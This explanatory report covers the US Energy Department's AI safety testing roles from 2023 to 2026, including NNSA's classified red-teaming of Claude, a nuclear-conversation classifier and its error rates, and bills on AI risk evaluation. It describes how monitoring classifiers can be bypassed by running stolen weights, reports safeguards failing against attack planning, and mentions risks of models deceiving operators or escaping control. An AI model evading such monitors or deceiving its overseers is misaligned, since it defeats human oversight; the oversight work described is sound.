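# The US Department of Energy's AI safety roles and Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centers

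## Why was the Energy Department asked to test AI models, and what was it told to do?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration gave the US Department of Energy (DOE) the jobs of testing AI models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, building public AI systems for science (a plan called FASST), and leasing federal land for AI data centers. The testing came first, under Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with this one on January 20, 2025. In October 2024, Biden also issued a national security memorandum, known as NSM-25, that set which agency would test for which danger. Trump replaced it in June 2026.

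### Why a company cannot test for nuclear risk alone

The Department of Energy (DOE) is in large part a weapons and science agency. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is in charge of nuclear weapons, nonproliferation (stopping the spread of such weapons) and nuclear counterterrorism. DOE also runs 17 national laboratories, which operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers at the time of DOE's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department in the summer of 2024. In DOE's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, made the case for her agency by calling it unique among federal agencies in how it merges science with national security.

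The worry behind the testing is that an AI model could help people without special training make or obtain a weapon. For many such dangers, a company can do much of the checking itself by hiring chemists or virologists to question the model, then grading the answers against the published literature.

Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge is harder because much of what a grader would need to know is Restricted Data, the legal category under the Atomic Energy Act for secret information on nuclear weapons design and nuclear materials. If a model confidently explains how to shape a bomb component, an engineer without a security clearance cannot tell how much of the explanation is correct, and so cannot tell whether the company has a problem. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory can tell, but cannot explain why to the engineer without disclosing secret information. The test questions are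 also sensitive, because a good set shows what a bomb builder has to get right.

This argument is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where more of the relevant science is in open journals. That difference partly explains why DOE got sole responsibility for testing AI models for nuclear risks but only shared responsibility for the other tests.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

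DOE's main assignment is in section 4.1(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to develop a plan for DOE's AI evaluation tools and testbeds. The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing. DOE had to write the plan, but it had to implement it only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". Only Congress can appropriate money, and the order came with none, so DOE would have to pay for the work from its existing funds or persuade Congress to provide more.

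At a minimum, the tools had to let DOE evaluate whether a model could generate outputs that represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security "threats or hazards". That range is wider than NNSA's own field and includes the department's civilian side, which deals with power grids and fuel supply.

DOE also had to make the tools and testbeds "capable of assessing near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", which meant building tests hard enough to measure abilities that no model yet had. A test built around current models soon becomes outdated, because once every new model gets full marks, the scores no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

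A further clause confined DOE to working "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". This restriction addresses a real problem, because testing a model's weapons knowledge can look a lot like weapons research to an outsider, and certainly to a foreign government. To measure how far a model can help with a weapon, a team has to pose weapons questions, collect the best answers and perhaps adjust the model to improve its answers.

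DOE was also to develop guardrails, or measures to reduce these risks, and to consult private AI laboratories, universities, civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate. The drafters told DOE twice in one paragraph to use existing solutions, which suggests that they wanted something soon and did not have a large new program in mind. Nothing in the paragraph required companies to give DOE their models or required DOE to publish the plan or the results.

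DOE had a supporting role elsewhere in the order. Section 4.1(a) required the Commerce Department, through its standards agency NIST, to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, in which experts test a system by trying to make it produce harmful outputs. Commerce was to coordinate with DOE on this, particularly on making testbeds available.

Section 4.2 covered reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such use. Companies had to tell the government their training plans, their red-teaming results and who held the model weights, the numerical parameters that determine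 a model's outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Commerce had to consult DOE and three other bodies in deciding which models were large enough to report. Until it decided, the threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports would give the government information about a model, but would not give DOE the model itself.

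Two documents from 2024 give some idea of what DOE had for testing AI models around the July deadline. In the memorandum with Commerce, which DOE's under secretary for science signed on July 22, four days before the plan was due, DOE offered to share information on its high-performance computers and "classified cloud-based testbeds". It therefore had, or expected soon to have, facilities where cleared staff could test models. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which announced the agreement in October, mentions "DOE's AI testbeds" as already existing. Neither document contains test results or a list of the models that DOE could evaluate.

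### The agreement with Commerce

The Commerce Department also had a body for testing AI models, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it had set up inside NIST. Because both departments were evaluating the same companies' models, the work had to be divided between them, and the memorandum was the first attempt to do so. It covers frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time, whether open or proprietary.

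Under the Department of Energy's memorandum, DOE would lead both classified and unclassified evaluations of radiological and nuclear threats. Commerce would "lead" unclassified evaluations in most other areas, including chemical, biological and cyber threats and loss of control over AI systems. DOE would also "perform" classified and unclassified evaluations of chemical and biological weapons before and after a model's release, but the memorandum does not specify who would lead the classified ones.

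Commerce also took on negotiating with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, so DOE, which had the weapons knowledge, relied on Commerce for models to test. In return, DOE would brief Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know on classified findings. It would also make its "best effort" to meet Commerce's requests for time on its computers.

The government had limited access to AI models because private firms owned them. In an October 2024 speech on NSM-25, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the government had shaped nuclear physics and space exploration from early on but owned little of the new AI technology (McKenzie 2024, *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*).

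DOE chose Helena Fu, director of its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, as its coordinator, and Commerce chose Elizabeth Kelly, director of AISI. They expected to meet at least once a year and to talk regularly about red-teaming and national security.

The memorandum is a statement of intentions. It creates no legally binding obligations and commits no funds or staff, and each department pays its own costs. The parties intended to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing, but NIST's director signed it on August 22, 2024, and they announced it 69 days later, on October 30.

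### NSM-25 and the nuclear testing task

By then Biden had turned much of the arrangement into instructions with deadlines. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on October 24, 2024, made AISI the main point of contact for AI companies and the leader of unclassified safety testing before models reach the public. The memorandum made an exception for nuclear risk, where DOE was to lead. Participation remained voluntary for companies.

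DOE's central task had a deadline of 120 days, or February 21, 2025. Working mainly through NNSA, and closely with AISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), it was to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of models' capacity to generate or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The wording implies that whatever DOE had built under the 2023 order did not yet amount to this. NSM-25 described the required infrastructure in some detail:

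- facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret information about threats;
- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model;
- technical and legal means of moving models quickly and securely into these facilities, whether they came from the government, from a company, or from the public release of their weights.

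The last item is there because both sides have something to protect. A company's weights are among its most valuable secrets, and the government's test questions are also secret. A full classified test requires moving one to where the other is kept, and the drafters chose to move the model.

DOE was to use the new capability for first evaluations by April 22, 2025 (180 days), and to finish each one within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at a suitable classification level. It had to test models largely as they were and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or other changes that could improve performance. Testing modified models matters because a model that refuses a question may still have the knowledge to answer it, and someone who obtains the weights can train it to stop refusing. The 30-day deadline began only when NNSA received a model, so it did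 not apply to models that companies did not share.

DOE had to send the president an assessment by July 21, 2025, 270 days after NSM-25 was issued, and at least once a year after that. It had to summarize each evaluation from the past 12 months, recommend any corrective action, and judge whether the scientific methods behind the tests were good enough. Corrective action could include steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data, so the drafters had evidently considered that a commercial model might produce some. NSM-25 did not require a public version of the assessment. AISI was to receive the results of each evaluation within 30 days of its completion, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

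The government was further behind on chemical and biological weapons, and NSM-25 first required a plan. DOE, AISI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 210 days, until May 22, 2025, to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations. They had to consider which evaluations to prioritize, how to protect sensitive material, and how to keep the tests from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development", the same concern that had led to the "solely" clause a year earlier. DOE also had until July 21 to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run such tests.

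The table combines the public text of NSM-25 with the memorandum between DOE and Commerce.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, mainly through NNSA | DOE, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | AISI leads; DOE also performs tests | No single leader; DOE, DHS and AISI to write a roadmap, DOE to run a pilot |
| Cyberattack | AISI | NSA |
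| AI systems acting on their own | AISI | No agency named |

Besides having DOE examine frontier models for danger, NSM-25 also directed it to help the country build more of them. This work included a pilot project on training frontier-scale models with computers and data in separate places, and a part in speeding up permits for AI infrastructure.

The plan's weakness was that most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden would leave office, as McKenzie pointed out the day after its release. Meeting those deadlines, including all the testing deadlines above, was up to the next administration.

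### What remained after January 2025

On the day he took office, Trump signed Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110. DOE lost its instruction to build evaluation tools for six kinds of threat. The revocation did not itself abolish any tool or laboratory, and it left NSM-25 in force. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*.

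On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single vendors. These official reasons have little to do with the nuclear testing of AI models.

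Under the public text of NSPM-11, the White House's replacement, DOE is to help plan secure computing facilities, apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission (the Trump administration's program for AI in science), and form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology, which may include joint red-teaming. The text contains no counterpart to the 120-day nuclear task, the annual assessment, or the chemical and biological roadmap. Testing may have continued anyway, because NNSA, which had tested Anthropic's model Claude, does not need a presidential memorandum to evaluate a model that a company offers it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could well include a nuclear testing task.

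The classified testing that the new administration has publicly set up focuses on hacking. Order 14409, also of June 2026, created a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The director of NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for lacking any outside check. The government then asks participating developers for access to models that meet the standard for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners.

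AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties still resemble those it had under the 2024 division of labor. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among them leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and coordinating with DOE and other agencies.

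Some of that work is public. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with the center. A Scale executive said the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. The center's own position is less settled, since the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information.

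The memorandum between DOE and Commerce may still be in force. Its five-year term runs to August 2029, and the signatories based it on the two departments' own statutes, so the revocation of Order 14110 did not automatically end it. But either side can leave on 30 days' notice, and the Department of Energy's text does not require a withdrawal to be announced publicly. By early August 2026, NIST had signed another memorandum, with DOE's Office of Science. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the new memorandum combines the agencies' AI expertise in fields such as quantum science. There is no sign that it replaces the earlier agreement on safety testing.

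In April 2026, DOE's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which checks whether someone could attack the AI models that help run the power grid. Biden's order addressed a different risk, that someone could use a model to harm the grid. Testbed users, including utilities, grid operators and technology vendors, upload a model and run a series of attacks on it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something else has failed. A utility choosing between two models can see which one withstands attack better, and by how much.

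## What did the nuclear agency test, and what is known of the results?

NNSA tested at least two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found. The public can examine only a by-product of the tests, a filter that NNSA and Anthropic built to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic published some figures on the filter's accuracy.

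### The tests of Claude

The work began in April 2024, three months before DOE's testing plan under Order 14110 was due and six months before NSM-25 gave DOE the lead on nuclear risk. NNSA staff began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to learn whether someone could misuse it, for instance to develop a weapon. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the testing took place in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first such test of a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which reported the pilot in November 2024.

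NNSA was also to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The pilot was due to run through February 2025, a month into the next president's term, and Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the transition. In August 2025, Anthropic described a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff and wrote that the two were still working together on evaluations. If "a year" is exact, the testing continued for a month or two after the pilot's planned end.

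Anthropic withheld the findings because the subject is sensitive, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore do not know how many questions NNSA asked, whether it retrained the models to stop them from refusing, or whether Claude ever produced something that a weapons scientist would want kept secret. NNSA later helped build a filter, but this is weak evidence of what the tests found, because a careful agency might do that either after finding a problem or after finding none but expecting one later.

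### OpenAI's biology study and the TRAINS Taskforce

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also worked with a DOE laboratory on evaluating risks in 2024, but in biology. That July it announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in New Mexico. Both OpenAI (2024) and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) linked the study to Order 14110. The laboratory funded the study from its own research budget, according to its publication *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), as one would expect, since the order provided no funding.

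The study was about "uplift", meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without one. Earlier experiments had found that GPT-4 gave people mild uplift in finding information relevant to biological threats, but they involved only written tasks, and someone can know every step of a laboratory procedure without being able to carry it out. OpenAI and Los Alamos therefore planned to have people work in a real laboratory, using harmless materials, with a model that could interpret images and respond by voice.

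Volunteers found the model's vision and voice features distracting, and the model repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one, so the researchers switched to o1, a text model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to insert a ready-made piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

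On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, against one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and switch on production of the protein. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that the study was too small for statistically significant results. By a standard test for small samples, which is not in their paper, chance would produce a gap at least this favorable to o1 about one time in four if o1 made no difference at all. The staff also helped people who got stuck, which would tend to reduce any difference between the groups. The laboratory's own summary, five months earlier, was less cautious and presented the findings as showing ways that AI can improve a novice's skills.

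On November 20, 2024, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair, to coordinate this kind of work across the government. DOE joined with ten of its 17 laboratories, including all three that work on nuclear weapons design (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). The other members came from the Defense Department (including NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) presents the taskforce as a way to carry out NSM-25 but gives no budget, schedule or list of models to test.

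### How the tests led to a nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. It should flag a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how a reactor works.

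NNSA could not tell Anthropic everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes a way around both obstacles:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
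2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.
3. Starting from NNSA's examples, they generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, so that nobody had to use real users' conversations. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the right labels.
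5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic then switched the classifier on for a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experiment.

The first step is the clever one, because an indicator can be useful without containing the secret information that makes it useful. A customs officer, for example, can learn which machine parts to stop without learning how to build the machine.

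The classifier has a narrower job than NNSA's tests, which were meant to find out what Claude could do. It monitors what people ask Claude and does not change the model's knowledge. It also works only where the developer can see the conversation. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or obtains them after the developer publishes them, can run the model without the classifier.

### What the accuracy figures are worth

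In preliminary tests on synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, labeling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic took the lack of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The figures support less than that. The classifier's only errors were concerning prompts that it missed, which made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. Anthropic published the rates but not this calculation. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and only 81 benign.

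The claim of no false alarms rests on only 81 benign conversations. A classifier that misjudged 3.6% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 81 right. By the usual statistical standard, the test is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%.

A rate of that size matters because almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 nuclear conversations are concerning, a figure chosen only for illustration. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. The number of false flags depends on how it treats the other 9,990:

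| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 or 10 | about half |
| 1% | about 100 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| 3.6% | about 360 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 39 |

Even at 1%, a reviewer would go through about a dozen flagged conversations to find one that deserved attention. That may be acceptable when the subject is nuclear weapons, but most of the flags would still be false alarms.

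Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. If it used the same prompts for both, the scores probably overstate the classifier's performance, since a system usually does better on examples it was trained on.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, people asked Claude about them, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these real conversations as concerning. Anthropic corrected the mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One question about enrichment might look odd alone, but many similar questions in the same week suggest that people are following the news. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic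 prompts do not capture well.

This second step can clear an innocent conversation, but it cannot catch a dangerous one that the classifier never flagged. In the test, the classifier missed about one concerning prompt in 20, and Anthropic described those prompts as clear examples. A skilled person would presumably try harder to hide their intent. It is encouraging that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's red-teamers sent to Claude in routine testing, without knowing the classifier was running. Anthropic gave no figures for this, and no error rates for real traffic.

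Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt the tool.

### Can a chatbot add to the danger?

The basic science of the atomic bomb is 80 years old, and much of it is in textbooks. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 without AI assistance. The hardest part of making a bomb is usually getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling this material, whereas someone planning a biological attack starts with naturally occurring substances and uses common laboratory equipment. On this view, the classifier guards against something that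 was never likely, and it wrongly flags ordinary users.

Wendin Smith, then head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could generate outputs that represent nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic argued for testing because models are becoming more capable, the physics used in reactors can also be used in weapons, and the stakes are high even though conversations about nuclear subjects are rare.

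The objection is strong for a lone amateur, but weaker for a government that already has the material, or a group that has stolen some, and is stuck on the engineering. Much of that engineering is still secret, and a model that could work it out would save them time. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, don't require enriched uranium or plutonium. The age of the science gives reason to expect modest results from the tests, but that is little reason not to run them, since even a finding that models add nothing would be useful.

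### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

Some of the secrecy is plainly necessary. If NNSA published its questions with Claude's best answers, it would give readers the same help it was testing for. Even a list of the questions Claude got wrong could reveal which published accounts of bomb design to distrust.

As a result, outsiders have to take the rest on trust. They cannot tell whether NNSA's testers tried hard, or whether the list of indicators covers the most important routes to a weapon. The Los Alamos biology study is a useful comparison because its numbers are public. It reports that one more person in the control group succeeded on a second attempt, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three out of five. Any reader can spot this discrepancy, whereas only the few people with clearance could catch a similar error in a classified report.

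Outside checks can also reveal problems that companies would rather not hear about. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). A similar check involving nuclear weapons would need graders with security clearances.

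Such graders don't have to work for the agency that wrote the test. The Federation of American Scientists, in its criticism of NSA's new role in testing models for hacking ability, proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors because they have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NNSA could do something similar. It could also publish how many questions it asked, what kinds of experts graded the answers, and whether a model did better than an internet search, without releasing any of the questions.

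### Testing in 2026

NNSA's partnership with Anthropic ran into trouble over a dispute unrelated to the nuclear testing. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. In early 2026, Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk". *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology.

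Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) recounts how relations with Anthropic improved after March, led by the White House, before a new dispute in June ended with Anthropic's models going offline. It is unclear what DOE's review concluded or whether NNSA has tested any of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. The White House memorandum of June 2026, which replaced NSM-25, requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". NNSA could therefore, in principle, keep testing a company's models after DOE had stopped buying them.

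DOE has no named role in the new testing program for frontier models, which Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, in Order 14409. NSA selects models for the program by their hacking ability, so a model that excelled at weapons physics but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* names the Treasury, NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to lead the work and lists several other agencies to consult. DOE could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate".

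Participation is voluntary, and the order bars using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that testing could miss problems if a large developer stays out or if 30 days is too short to find them. By late August, the NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

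### Bills to give DOE a testing role by law

An act of Congress could give DOE a duty that a new president could not cancel on his first day. One attempt, the Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024, would have included AI risk evaluation in a much larger research program costing $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill is now defunct, according to *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

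In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which is mainly about testing and is far tougher on companies than anything Biden ordered. Within 90 days of its passage, DOE would have to set up a program to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as in Order 14110. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

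That would solve the problem of access, which depended on companies' goodwill under Biden. It would also extend DOE's work well beyond weapons, since the program would collect data on the likelihood that a system would escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or badly damage labor markets, among other things. The 2024 division of responsibilities had left tests for loss of control to AISI, and DOE, as a weapons and science agency, may have no special expertise in labor markets.

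A developer would comply with the bill by joining the program and supplying what DOE asks for, so it could still release a model that did badly in the tests. DOE would give participating companies a formal report on the risks it had found, and within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing. DOE would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligent AI, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

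The bill had not become law when the AGORA database's editors collected its text in February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). If it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

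## What was FASST, and what became of it?

FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology) was DOE's 2024 proposal to build its own AI models for science and national security. Congress never passed the bill that would have established it. In November 2025 Trump issued an order launching the Genesis Mission, under which DOE does much of the same scientific work. The order does not include AI safety research like that planned under FASST.

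### Why DOE wanted its own models

DOE already had much of what an AI developer needs. Its accelerators, X-ray sources and genomics facilities produced huge amounts of scientific data, and its nuclear weapons work produced secret data as well. Its laboratories employed over 40,000 scientists and engineers, some with security clearances. In 2022 its Frontier supercomputer had more capacity than the next four in the world ranking combined.

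Much of the fastest progress in AI was happening in companies. The national laboratories held a series of workshops on AI in the summer of 2022 and published the results in 2023 as *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. In it, Carter, Feddema and colleagues warned that AI specialists were leaving the laboratories for industry, whose aims "only partially align" with DOE's. For example, a company has little commercial reason to train a model on neutron-scattering data. ChatGPT reached 100 million users while they were compiling the report, and they added a second argument, that someone had to understand the unexpected abilities of such models and the risks to society.

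DOE announced FASST on May 7, 2024. David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, whose Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies ran the initiative, said it would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in.

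### The four pillars

DOE released a roadmap on July 16, 2024, in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It divided the work into four "pillars", which Fu's office described in slides that September, the Department of Energy's *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024):

- **AI-ready data.** DOE would convert its scientific data, both classified and unclassified, into a form that models could train on. Measurements from its particle accelerators are one example.
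- **Computing infrastructure and platforms.** DOE would build more energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, partly through agreements with vendors. It had done this before in its Exascale Computing Project, when it helped companies design components of the chips that now power leading AI models.
- **Safe, secure and trustworthy models.** DOE would train very large models for science and study how they behaved. One such model might learn from chemical data in the way that a chatbot learns from text.
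- **Applications.** DOE would adapt the models to particular problems, such as designing batteries from abundant materials. It would also connect them to laboratories where robots run experiments, and use the results to train better models.

### What the safety pillar promised

Despite its name, the third pillar was mainly a plan to build models. The slides cover safety in one sentence: developing the models would "also" show how large AI systems behave, which would help DOE "predict and manage emergent behaviors". Emergent behaviors are abilities or habits that appear as models grow, although nobody trained for them. The slides do not name specific tests.

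This research would have differed from NNSA's tests of Claude, which Anthropic had already built. A laboratory that trains its own model can study it in ways that an outside tester usually cannot. It knows exactly what data went into the model, and it can save copies at different stages of training and test each one to see when a dangerous ability appears. It can also leave out some of the data and train the model again.

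But finding out when a model becomes dangerous may require building a dangerous one. DOE would also have trained some of its models on secret data. Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that keeping all such models at DOE could give adversaries "a single point of attack".

The September slides list model testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats under Order 14110, separately from FASST. But when DOE asked the public for advice on FASST, it included a question about its "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests".

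The Department of Energy AI Act, the bill to establish FASST, was more specific about safety than DOE's slides. It would have given DOE three years to set up research on AI risks, reliability and alignment, defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions. DOE would also have run a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, starting with a list of dangers that had to include helping to make weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against human intentions. Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the act would not have required companies to hand over their models.

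### How far the bill got

Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the bill on July 10, 2024. As introduced, it authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. Biden's budget request for the initiative was much smaller, at $455 million. Kaushik thought the initiative would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

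An authorization act sets up a program and states how much Congress may give it, but DOE can't spend anything until Congress also passes an appropriation, which it normally does one year at a time and often for less than the authorized amount. Even if the bill had passed unchanged, DOE might have received much less than $12 billion. News coverage sometimes confused authorization with appropriation. Utility Dive, for example, called the $2.4 billion an "annual appropriation".

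The bill did not pass. On November 21, 2024, the energy committee sent the full Senate a rewritten version that dropped the $12 billion. It kept FASST, at least eight AI research centers and the hiring of at least 500 researchers, but specified no funding for any of them. The bill's last recorded action was its placement on the Senate calendar that day. Both it and a House bill introduced in September 2024 lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025. The House bill would have provided $300 million a year, an eighth of the Senate bill's original annual figure, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

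### What the public told DOE

In September 2024 the Department of Energy (2024) asked for public comments on FASST, with a deadline of November 11. A month after the deadline, it reopened the comment period through its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), citing "overwhelming public interest". The new deadline was February 17, 2025, four weeks into Trump's term, so some comments may have arrived after the administration that requested them had left office.

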